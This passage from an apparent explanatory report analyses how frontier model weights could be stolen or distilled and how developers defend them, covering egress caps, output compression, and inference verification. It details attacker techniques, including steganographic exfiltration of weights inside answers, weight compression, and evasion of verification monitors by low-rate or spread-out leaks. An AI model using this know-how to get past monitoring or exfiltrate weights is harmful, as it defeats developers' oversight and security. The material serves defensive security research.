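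If the exchanges were spread evenly, each account made only about 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily produce. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the whole campaign used about 1.3 billion tokens a day, or roughly one part in 8,000 of the 10 trillion a day in the middle estimate for a popular model's traffic. To detect the campaign, a developer has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts are connected.

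In September the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation that accused six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which models each company had targeted. They accused Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, and said that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also argued that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data it had obtained this way.

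The agencies alleged that the companies hid their traffic by sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying details, and through a gray market of relay services. When a developer blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another.

These numbers and attributions come from the accusers, who have not published the underlying account data. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment. The US agencies were cautious about the Chinese government's role, saying only that it was probably aware of the campaigns.

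Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped the companies. CyberScoop quotes the agencies calling it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Reuters reported in November that two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The scale of the campaigns suggests that the companies found the answers valuable, but it can't show how good their models would have been without those answers.

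Protecting the weights file cannot stop distillation, because someone distilling a model needs only its answers. Even with encryption, an isolated training cluster and a tamperproof server, anyone with an account would still get the same answers. The developer can only limit who gets answers and how much each answer reveals.

Anthropic vets customers more closely than it used to, and it shows users a summary of the model's reasoning in place of the full text. ai.rud.is reports that on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also has a smaller model paraphrase the comments Claude writes between steps of a task. To test these measures, Anthropic trained other models on Claude's transcripts, with and without the changes. The protected transcripts helped those models clearly less on coding and hacking tests, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic concedes that the defenses are "not yet highly robust"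 against someone who tries to get around them.

The US agencies proposed a more aggressive measure, in which a developer could subtly alter its answers to suspected distillers without telling them, spoiling the student model's training data. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. That seems a serious drawback, because a distilling account can closely resemble a busy programmer's.

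Someone with access to a model can also use it for distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and makes another model measurably better at high-risk tasks. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks means collecting about 700 a day, which a simple script with a working key could do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) considered distillation by far the most worrying use that the contractors could have made of Mythos Preview. Anthropic has not reported that they did this.

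### Why the student is not the original

A distilled model has its own weights. The copier pays to further train a model it already has, and the resulting student imitates the teacher best on the kinds of prompts the copier collected. On other prompts, the student relies on its earlier training. It may also lack skills that depend on reasoning the teacher's developer keeps hidden, which is presumably why some distillers tried to make models write that reasoning out. The US agencies described prompts that instruct a model to imagine and narrate the thinking behind an answer it has already given.

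Someone who steals the weights doesn't need to do any of this. They get every ability the model has, including those the developer blocks with filters outside the weights, and they can retrain the model or study how it works. They also don't need continued access to the developer's models, as a distiller does because its collected answers go out of date when a better teacher appears. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model fits that pattern. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time.

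The student may still perform nearly as well as its teacher on the tasks the copier cares about. A student that can write malicious software nearly as well as its teacher is dangerous even if it is worse at other tasks, and the copier decides whether it has any safeguards.

In principle, a customer can also recover some of the real weights through an API. RAND's catalog lists this attack separately, as model extraction. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues carried it out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model's last matrix turns a list of at most a few thousand numbers into a score for each possible token, and there are often about 100,000 tokens. Every list of scores the model produces therefore follows a pattern that depends on that matrix. The researchers collected enough lists to recover the whole last matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of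 coordinates, for under $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted the API features the attack had used. The method does not reveal any of a model's other layers.

### Whether anyone has taken weights from a serving fleet

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading developer's closed weights from the machines that serve them has been publicly confirmed. Both leaks that RAND counted began with copies the developer had handed out. Mistral had given its model to a customer, and Meta had sent its first LLaMA model to approved researchers about a week before it appeared online in March 2023.

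That absence is only moderately reassuring. A developer learns of a theft only if its monitoring detects it, and a state that succeeded would have no reason to announce it. Developers don't always announce break-ins either. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the company's technology, though not from the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company told its staff that April, but the public didn't learn of it until *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

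The law doesn't guarantee that a theft of model weights will be disclosed. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report such a theft to the state only if the theft results in death or injury. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed to report stolen weights in a wider range of cases, but to regulators, not the public.

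If Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns is right, the companies behind them probably did not have the weights of the models they were querying. A company that had Claude's weights would have little reason to manage 25,000 fake accounts to collect its answers. This evidence is indirect, and an intelligence service could still hold a copy of the weights that it hasn't shared with those companies.

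## Capping how much data can leave

An intruder who takes over a serving machine still has to get the weights out of the data center. The weights are huge compared with the text that the machine normally sends to customers, so a developer can defend them by capping how much data leaves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described this defense in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*.

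He proposed an egress cap, or upload limit, on the cables that carry data out of the building. If the equipment can physically pass only so many bytes a day, an attacker can't send more, even with full control of every computer behind it. The developer then has to protect a simple device that limits and counts outgoing data, which is much easier than removing every flaw from the serving software. A cap wouldn't protect most secrets, such as source code or a dissident's emails, because they are small enough to fit under any usable limit. But a terabyte of weights, which a fast connection can carry in minutes, would take a day to send under a cap of 1 terabyte a day. That cap is about 93 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a home internet connection.

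### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs, in days, is

*T* = (*M* / *k*) / (*B* · *s*)

*M* is the size of the weights, and *k* is how many times smaller the thief can make them before sending. *B* is the daily cap on outgoing data, and *s* is the share of it the thief can use.

The developer can't set *B* below what customers need, so *B* depends on how much text the model writes. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 1-terabyte model and an outflow of 1 terabyte a day, its estimate for all of OpenAI's text. A thief who sent the weights uncompressed and used the whole outflow (*k* = 1, *s* = 1) would need one day.

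Both figures are uncertain. The researchers based their estimate of the outflow on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. They put that at 500 gigabytes, assumed that half of it was output, and guessed that OpenAI produces four times as much, which gives 1 terabyte a day. But at their own rate of two bytes per token, a trillion tokens is 2 terabytes, which would raise the final figure to 4 terabytes. A commenter on the post thought that only about a tenth of all tokens are output, which would lower it to 0.8 terabytes. The commenter's own estimates, which started from Google's token counts, were 1 to 10 terabytes a day for each data center and 1 to 10 terabytes for the weights of a leading model. With those ranges, *T* could be anywhere from 2.4 hours to 10 days.

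The time needed to steal the weights depends heavily on how the developer spreads its traffic. Suppose customers receive 10 terabytes of text a day and the weights take up 3 terabytes, as assumed earlier for a frontier model. If all the traffic leaves through one site, a thief there needs about 7 hours to copy the weights. If the developer splits the traffic evenly over ten sites and caps each at 1 terabyte a day, a thief at one site needs three days. But a thief inside all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and still finish in about 7 hours. A break-in at one of a provider's data centers may well extend to the others.

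The weights also have to reach every site that serves them. If they travel over the network, the sending site needs an exception to its cap, and a thief may be able to exploit that exception. Greenblatt suggested training in a separate data center with even tighter limits and then physically carrying the weights to the one that serves customers.

Setting *s* to 1 is a worst case, because a thief who used the whole flow would cut off every customer. A thief could avoid this by using only spare capacity. The cap has to allow for the busiest hour of the day, so if average traffic is half of the peak, customers leave half of the daily allowance unused. A developer can stop a thief from using it by checking that the data leaving the building matches the answers customers receive.

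The thief then has to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) puts the usable share at a tenth or less, based on earlier research that hid up to 5 bits in each English word. Sending a word as plain text takes about 40 bits. With *s* at 0.1, the one-day theft takes ten days. Greenblatt also expected the share to be small, because users would notice if many answers became strange or worse.

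### An inner and an outer data center

Greenblatt's main idea for lowering the cap was to compress the strong model's answers with the help of a weaker model. The strong model's weights stay in an inner data center. An outer data center serves customers, and both centers have a copy of the weaker model.

When a request arrives, the outer center numbers it and passes it to the inner center, along with a random seed if the answer involves chance. The strong model writes the answer. For each token of that answer, the weaker model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the inner center sends out only the information needed to correct those predictions. The outer center runs the same weaker model, uses the corrections to rebuild the answer exactly, and sends it to the customer.

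This technique is arithmetic coding. Sending an answer takes a number of bits very close to the distillation loss *L* given earlier, with logarithms in base 2 and *q* as the weaker model's probability for each token the strong model wrote. A token takes about 0.015 bits if the weaker model assigned it a probability of 99%, and about 6.6 bits if it assigned 1%. A developer can therefore reduce outgoing traffic by distilling its strong model into the weaker one. The developer must be able to tolerate the theft of the weaker model, because a copy sits in the exposed outer center. Greenblatt suggested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the weaker model for GPT-5.

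Several kinds of data don't need to leave the inner center. The prompt, which is often much longer than the answer, doesn't have to be sent back out because the outer center already has it. If the strong model writes several drafts and picks the best, only that draft has to leave. The model's hidden reasoning can usually stay inside. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in an intermediate data center next door, with its own limit on what leaves.

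Greenblatt also sketched the building, which would have thick concrete walls and a single entrance for staff, power and data. The outgoing cable would be too slow to carry the whole file quickly, even if every other control failed. Optical splitters would feed copies of the signal to several independent counters, some made from unusual hardware so that one hidden backdoor couldn't defeat them all. Staff would work in groups of five, watch one another and be searched on the way out. The designers would also have to account for subtler signals, such as information that a compromised machine encodes in the timing of its messages.

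His colleague Fabien Roger ran a small experiment on the compression. He trained a larger model from the open Pythia family on a set of answers, trained a smaller one to imitate it, and measured how well the smaller one predicted the larger one's text. The predictions were good enough to compress the text to less than 1 bit per token, compared with about 16 bits uncompressed. For a given gap in size between the two models, compression improved as both got bigger. But going below 0.1 bits per token looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the larger model to write text that the smaller one could predict.

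At 0.1 bits per token, the cap might prevent a thief from ever getting all the weights through that channel, because the model might send out less data in its whole working life than its weights contain. Greenblatt thought this was possible for a developer's best model. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, developers get the most from their computing budget by training on about 20 tokens for each weight. If customers then ran vastly more tokens through the model than it saw in training, it would probably have been worth spending more on a better model. He concluded that the number of tokens a model writes might be fairly close to its number of weights. The argument is weaker for models that developers keep small and train for longer so that they are cheap to run.

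He imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights writing a short book for every person on Earth, 800 trillion tokens in all. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights.

Weights haven't grown that fast, at least at Anthropic. Suppose a 3-terabyte model writes a trillion tokens a day, a tenth of the earlier middle estimate of traffic. In six months it would write about 180 trillion tokens. If each token compresses to 0.1 bits, that is 2.3 terabytes, still less than the weights. At 1 bit, closer to what Roger measured, it is 23 terabytes, nearly eight times the weights. So the strong version of the idea still depends on better compression than Roger's experiment achieved.

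Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the proposal would, at a fairly low cost, work well enough to force a thief to get past the data center's physical security. He estimated about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defense. He wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. He also noted that even with a perfect cap, an intruder could run the model unmonitored on the developer's own machines.

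### Shrinking the answers

Rinberg and colleagues tested compression on two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Using predictions from Mistral 7B, a small open model, they compressed the chatbots' answers to 18% of their original size. They then trained LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to one kind of text, for topics such as medicine and math. These reduced the answers to 9% of their original size, or 10% when the software had to choose the LoRA from the prompt alone. By comparison, the common compression program gzip reduces text such as Wikipedia to about a third of its original size.

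Customers would still receive every word of the original answer. In the basic case of 1 terabyte of weights and 1 terabyte of text a day, the developer could lower its cap enough that stealing the weights would take 5 to 10 days instead of one.

A developer could shrink the outgoing data further if customers accepted differently worded answers. The researchers asked a model to rewrite its answers to math and coding problems as briefly as possible, while keeping enough information for a reader to infer the result. After compression, the rewritten answers were about 3% of the original size. The researchers estimated that stealing the weights would take 20 days with this method, though a ratio of 3% alone would give 33 days.

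Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Anthropic's Haiku, attempts a problem, asks the larger Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revises its answer based on the replies. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the inner data center can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions. Only the replies leave, and they take ten bits, compared with about 18,000 for a typical Opus answer to a problem from AIME, a difficult math contest.

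By asking questions, Haiku corrected between 23% and 72% of the problems that it had first got wrong and Opus could solve on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. If the method worked every time, a theft in the basic case would take 250 days, but Rinberg and colleagues wrote that the method was "not ready to be put into production". Haiku sometimes checked each step of a solution whose starting point was wrong. On coding problems, it asked about minor details such as whether to add type hints and missed the bug.

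On the easier tests, most of the improvement came from having Haiku generate questions about its own work. Haiku did nearly as well when it answered those questions itself as when Opus answered them, so those results are weak evidence of how much of Opus's ability can pass through ten bits. Opus's answers helped more on the harder tests, where the method also failed more often.

A developer could send the full compressed answer whenever the questions failed, but those answers would then make up most of the traffic. Suppose the method shrinks half of the text to 0.4% of its original size, and the other half shrinks only to 10%. The average is then 5.2%, and the 250 days fall to about 19.

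### Shrinking the stolen weights

A thief can compress model weights further than developers do. Developers already store weights with fewer bits than they used in training, so that the model runs faster and on fewer chips, but the compressed model must still work well and run efficiently. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. They shrank it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they call 16-fold compression, although the ratio is closer to 14. They then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what its developer had used. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits per weight, or 28-fold compression, the score was 48.4%.

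A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, or roughly 11-fold compression. But the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Their other measurements suggested that larger models are easier to compress. They could shrink Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, 160-fold while keeping its weights numerically close to the originals, but they lacked the computing resources to test whether the compressed model still worked well.

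The paper's headline range of 16-fold to 100-fold compression is therefore well supported only near its lower end, and only for a model perhaps a thousandth the size of a frontier one. A multiple-choice exam also may not reveal damage to the long reasoning and agent work that make a frontier model valuable. And the stolen file may already be compact. If the serving copy uses 8 bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits makes it only 7 times smaller.

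Even a 7-fold reduction would cancel most of the benefit a developer gets from compressing its answers tenfold. The cases below assume a 3-terabyte model and an ordinary outflow of 1 terabyte a day.

| Thief's compression | Outflow allowed per day | Share the thief can use | Time to steal the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 terabyte | All | 3 days |
| None | 1 terabyte | A tenth | 30 days |
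| None | 100 gigabytes, with answers compressed tenfold | All | 30 days |
| 16-fold | 100 gigabytes | All | 45 hours |
| 100-fold | 100 gigabytes | All | 7 hours |

No row combines compressed answers with a thief who can use only a tenth of the flow, because the two protections overlap. The one-tenth share assumes 5 hidden bits in a 40-bit word. Compression cuts the average word to 4 bits, but a thief who can manipulate the choice of words may be able to use nearly all 4, only about 1 bit less than without compression. Compression still helps because its cap holds even if nobody inspects the text for hidden data.

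Whether 45 hours is enough depends on how quickly the developer notices. Anthropic's monitoring missed the contractors' use of Mythos Preview for about two weeks. A theft of weights might be easier to spot, since it would move far more data. To give itself 30 days to notice a thief who can compress the weights 16-fold, the developer would have to limit the usable outflow to about 6 gigabytes a day.

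Developers can also try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, but this raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%. They also tested an idea from AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which the server keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They found a way to undo the rearrangement in a single layer, though rebuilding a whole model looked much harder.

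They had more success with a watermark that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived light retraining, but they didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

Greenblatt considered a more ambitious thief, who would use the developer's own chips to distill the model into a smaller one and then steal the smaller model. He thought this would be hard to hide because it would use many chips for a long time.

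### Images, speech and agents

All these estimates assume the model sends out text. Other kinds of output are much larger, and a cap has to leave room for them. Brown and colleagues estimated how much data an average user would receive under four patterns of use. They assumed a model of 3.6 terabytes and a thief with 200,000 fake accounts who can hide stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. Their inputs give the times below.

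| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Time, full weights | Time, weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

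Some of the assumptions favor the thief. The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has reported used about an eighth as many accounts as assumed here, and with that many the theft would take about four years instead of 188 days. Compressing the weights 32-fold would also damage the model somewhat, judging by the results for the small Qwen model. But the differences between the rows don't depend on these assumptions. One picture a day increases the outflow about fiftyfold, and half an hour of speech a thousandfold.

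If the developer has a probability *p* of detecting the theft on any given day, a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1%, which gives an 83% chance of completing the 188-day theft and a 0.2% chance of completing the 16-year one. With *p* at 1%, the chance for the 188-day theft falls to 15%. The researchers acknowledged that *p* should rise when the thief sends more data, but left this out of their model, so the shortest times in the table are probably too optimistic for the thief.

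A developer can keep media traffic away from the valuable weights by running the language model on machines that send out only text and using separate machines to turn that text into speech, pictures or video. A thief who broke into the language model's machines would then be limited by the tight cap for text, however much video customers watch. This works only if separate, less valuable models produce the media. If a single model generates speech or images directly, its machines have to send them out.

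Agents are harder to separate, because much of what they send is the model's own writing. An agent working on a program issues commands, writes files and sends requests to outside tools, often for hours without a person reading its output. Rinberg and colleagues collected rough figures from about 20 people working on AI safety, whose API calls and agents produced about 5 gigabytes of outgoing data a week. If that was the total for the group, each person received about 36 megabytes a day on average, more than a thousand times the 10 pages of text in the table. The sample is very small and unusual, but it suggests that caps sized for chat would be much too low for heavy agent use. Data may also be easier to hide in an agent's files and commands than in a chat answer, since fewer people look at them.

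In the same figures, the model took in about 20 times as much data as it sent out. This helps the defender, because an egress cap only has to allow for outgoing data. If the agents' tools run inside the inner data center, most of their intermediate files can stay there. But an agent that browses the web or works on a customer's own computers has to send data out.

A cap also does little to protect anything small. Rinberg and colleagues considered an organization that runs a public model on its own hardware with a private LoRA of 100 megabytes. With 1 gigabyte of ordinary traffic a day, a thief could take the LoRA in 2.4 hours, and an encryption key or a training secret in moments. Distillation also stays under any cap that lets the product work. At the earlier guess of 2,000 tokens per exchange, the distillation campaign that Anthropic attributed to people affiliated with Alibaba came to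 about 115 gigabytes over six weeks.

### Anthropic's limits since 2025

Anthropic put a version of this idea into use in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections and placed what it called "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the computing environments that hold its weights. It described these controls as more unusual and experimental than many of its other new measures, which it considered established good practice. If outgoing traffic rises unexpectedly, the company's security systems can detect the rise and block the traffic. Setting up the controls also forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

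The limits in 2025 were not yet low enough to provide the protection Greenblatt described. Anthropic expected that "over time" they would make it very difficult for an attacker who had already broken deep into its systems to take the weights before someone noticed. The company also wrote that it might eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks, and that the bandwidth controls were a step toward that.

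In February 2026, Anthropic still claimed only that the controls made stealing several terabytes "more time-consuming and detectable." It did not say they made it very difficult. The August risk report still listed the controls, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic withheld its caveats about some measures, and these controls may be among them.

In its own descriptions, the company doesn't give a number for the cap or say how it varies between sites. It also doesn't say whether it uses dedicated hardware to enforce the cap, as the draft SL5 standard would require, or software that an intruder might change. Outsiders therefore can't assign a value to *B* or use the formula to calculate how long a theft from Anthropic would take.

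By October 2026, Anthropic had started work on stricter measures. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes prototypes of air-gapped workflows and a plan to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The company had also built a prototype of inference verification, which checks that outputs really came from the model. Combined with a cap, this could reduce *s*, because a thief who alters answers to hide stolen data in them would risk failing the check.

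## Checking that outputs came from the model

A cap limits how much text leaves a data center, but an intruder who controls a serving machine can still hide pieces of the weights in the wording of answers sent to customers, a technique called steganography.

A developer can block long strings of numbers, or use a second language model to flag answers that read strangely, but a capable attacker can write text that passes both filters. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) proposes a stricter check called inference verification. The developer knows which model a serving machine should be running. If it keeps a record of each request, it can run the same model on the same request on a trusted machine and see whether the same words come out.

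### Replaying an answer

Models choose their words partly at random, so a replay has to use the same random numbers as the original. Computers generate these from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In one common method, the serving program works out a total for each possible token *i*,

*ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

and picks the token with the highest total. Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for the token, *g*ᵢ is a random number derived from the seed, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. Suppose *T* is 1 and the model is continuing "the cat sat". It gives "on" a score of 5.0 and "beside" a score of 4.0, and the seed adds 0.3 and 0.8. The totals are 5.3 and 4.8, so the program must pick "on". If the customer received "beside", something changed the result.

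The gateway logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and model version. A separate verification server picks logged requests at random, replays them and reports discrepancies to the security team.

The verification server feeds the prompt and the logged answer through the model together and works out which token should have come next at each position. If it generated a new answer instead, a single different token would change the context for everything after it, and the two texts would diverge. Replay is also faster because the whole text already exists, so the chips can process every position in parallel, while generation has to go one token at a time. Rinberg's team estimates that replay is 3 to 10 times as fast.

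The server also needs to replay very little of the traffic. If an attacker has altered 1% of all messages, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered message, and a sample of 12,460 has about the same chance of including at least 100. The sample size needed doesn't grow with the traffic. If a developer sends out 1 terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte messages, that is 500 million messages, and a sample of 12,460 is about one in 40,000 of them.

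In principle, a serving machine could instead supply a mathematical proof that it ran the right model, but this is still far too slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that took about 13.9 hours to run and prove a single inference on Llama-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

### Why an honest replay can differ

In practice, a small share of tokens differ between an answer and its replay even when nobody has interfered, so a difference alone does not prove tampering.

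The cause is rounding. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. These differences slightly change the model's scores, which can change the token it picks when two are nearly tied.

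A chip that repeats the same calculation gets the same result, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. But a serving program handles many requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so the same request can get a different answer when the server is busier. A different type of chip can also change the order. Some models vary more because they send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny difference in the scores used to choose experts can change which ones they use.

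*DiFR*, a companion paper (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the replay used the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible candidates. Rinberg's team also sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with a fixed seed and mapped how the answers diverged. About 95% of the points on the map had only one continuation. On their own machine, with a small Llama model and no other users, the figure was 99.8%, which suggests that much of the variation comes from running a large, busy service.

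Developers can remove some of this noise by forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, but this slows them down. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing exact repeatability could cut throughput for a whole group of requests by 56%. The slowdown is shrinking, however. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) described a method that increased the time per token by only 4% to 17%, while the existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal serving. Those existing modes also aren't fully repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) found that two popular serving programs still gave mismatches when other conditions varied, such as how the program split up a long prompt.

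### How much data could still get out

Because of this noise, the verification server has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly explain. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each token is under honest conditions and call it safe if the estimate is above a threshold. They call a token below the threshold suspicious if the model ranked it near the top before adding the random numbers, and dangerous otherwise.

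The researchers then calculated the most information an attacker could send by any method without setting off the check. If the server would accept *n* different tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, which is zero for one token and 1 bit for two. Without verification, a free choice from the whole vocabulary carries about 16 bits.

They tested the check on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. Each model answered 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information to smuggle out weights. If 1 terabyte of text leaves each day, that is less than 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the check only slightly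 less effective.

The paper's abstract gives the false alarm rate for this result as 10⁻² (1%), but the main text gives it as 10⁻²% (0.01%). The main text is almost certainly right, since the charts also show the rate in percent. This rate is per token, so an honest answer of 500 tokens has about a 5% chance of containing at least one token that the check flags as dangerous.

The 200-fold slowdown assumes that a thief could otherwise use the entire outflow. Brown and colleagues assumed a thief could use only a tenth of it, in which case verification slows the theft by a further factor of about 20, still a large improvement. The 0.5% is an upper limit, and the researchers expect real attacks to achieve less.

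### Adding compression

A thief can compress the weights before sending them, which removes much of the delay. The table assumes 1 terabyte of text leaves each day. Its last two columns apply to a thief who stays within the 0.5% limit.

| Thief's compression | 1-terabyte model, no verification | 1-terabyte model, verified | 3-terabyte model, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 200 days | 600 days |
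| 16-fold | 90 minutes | 12.5 days | 37.5 days |
| 100-fold | 14 minutes | 2 days | 6 days |

Of the two compression ratios, only the 16-fold one has good experimental support, and that comes from a very small model.

Verification exposes a thief who sends data faster than the limit but doesn't physically stop the transfer, so somebody still has to respond in time. The second column therefore also applies to a thief who doesn't mind getting caught. With 16-fold compression, that thief could finish in an hour and a half, possibly before anyone had looked at an alarm. A developer could hold back each answer until the verification server has approved it, but that would mean replaying all the traffic and making customers wait longer.

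A low egress cap is the better defense against such a fast theft. If the developer compresses its answers tenfold and lowers the cap to 100 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 15 hours instead of 90 minutes. The lower cap doesn't delay a slow thief, who was already sending at most 5 gigabytes a day. So the two defenses are worth having together, but their delays don't multiply.

### Combining evidence from many answers

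Rinberg's team scored individual tokens and left operators to decide how many bad scores should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) tested the simplest policy, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. Across 250 honest answers, this policy raised a false alarm in 98% to 100% of trials, depending on the model.

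The earlier paper's error rate of 0.01% predicts this. The 250 answers contained roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, so that rate would produce 5 to 11 false alarms. The policy also missed the researchers' simple attack completely, because the rule classed the attack's tokens as suspicious but never as dangerous.

Counting mismatches wouldn't work well either, since between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one. The researchers looked instead for mismatches at positions where the replay had a clear winner, which rounding rarely explains. They measured how often these occur in honest answers and then kept a running score of the evidence. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

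1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* controls how strongly each answer moves the score. If *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean answer halves it. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is then 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score isn't expected to grow. Four mismatches in a row would raise it from 1 to about 915.

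The monitor computes seven scores of this kind, each with a different definition of a clear winner, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. A score with no tendency to grow has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200 times its starting value, by a theorem from probability theory. The researchers add another 0.5% for the risk that they underestimated *q*. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, if honest traffic keeps behaving as it did when they measured it.

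Tests of the monitor used four open models with between 3 billion and 32 billion weights. The monitor flagged no honest streams of answers. It caught the simple attack in every trial, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. A better-informed attacker sometimes went undetected when leaking data at very low rates.

The simple attack carried at most 0.18 bits per token, so those 6 to 14 answers would have contained less than 100 bytes of stolen data. A real verification server would replay only a sample of answers. If it checked one answer in 40,000 and kept a separate score for each machine, a compromised machine could send up to about 4 megabytes before triggering the alarm, a tiny part of a 3-terabyte model. But operators might not know which answers to group together. An attacker could spread the altered answers over many machines or accounts, and unaltered answers from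 the same machines would dilute the evidence.

The 1,000 trials for each model also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials would, because the researchers drew every trial from the same 250 test answers. The trials show that the order of the answers hardly matters, but not how the monitor would perform on new kinds of traffic.

### Where verification falls short

Nobody has published a test on a frontier model. The largest model in either study had 32 billion weights, perhaps a hundredth as many as a 3-terabyte model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also processed one request at a time, which avoids the noise of a busy server. On a real service, genuine outputs may differ more from their replays, in which case the monitor would need more evidence to recognize an attack.

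Neither study tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up serving. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which typically makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. The replay would have to reproduce this procedure too, and some versions accept more than one possible token, which gives an attacker more tokens to choose from.

Checking outputs is also harder when a fleet has several kinds of chip. Karvonen and colleagues could detect even small changes in how a model ran when the replay used the same hardware and software as the original, but they sometimes missed the smallest changes when the two runs used different Nvidia chips. A company like Anthropic, which serves Claude on chips from three suppliers, might need a verification server for each type. It would also have to measure honest traffic again after any significant change to the serving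 software, when it was sure that nobody had already broken in.

Verification offers little protection for small secrets. An encryption key is only about 32 bytes, so an attacker could send it long before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. Verification can do more to protect medium-sized files. Stealing the 100-megabyte LoRA in the earlier example would take 20 days instead of 2.4 hours if the thief could use only 0.5% of the traffic. Verification checks only the words of the answers, so it doesn't stop an attacker from sending data through the timing of messages or a forgotten administrative connection, or from copying the weights out of a backup.

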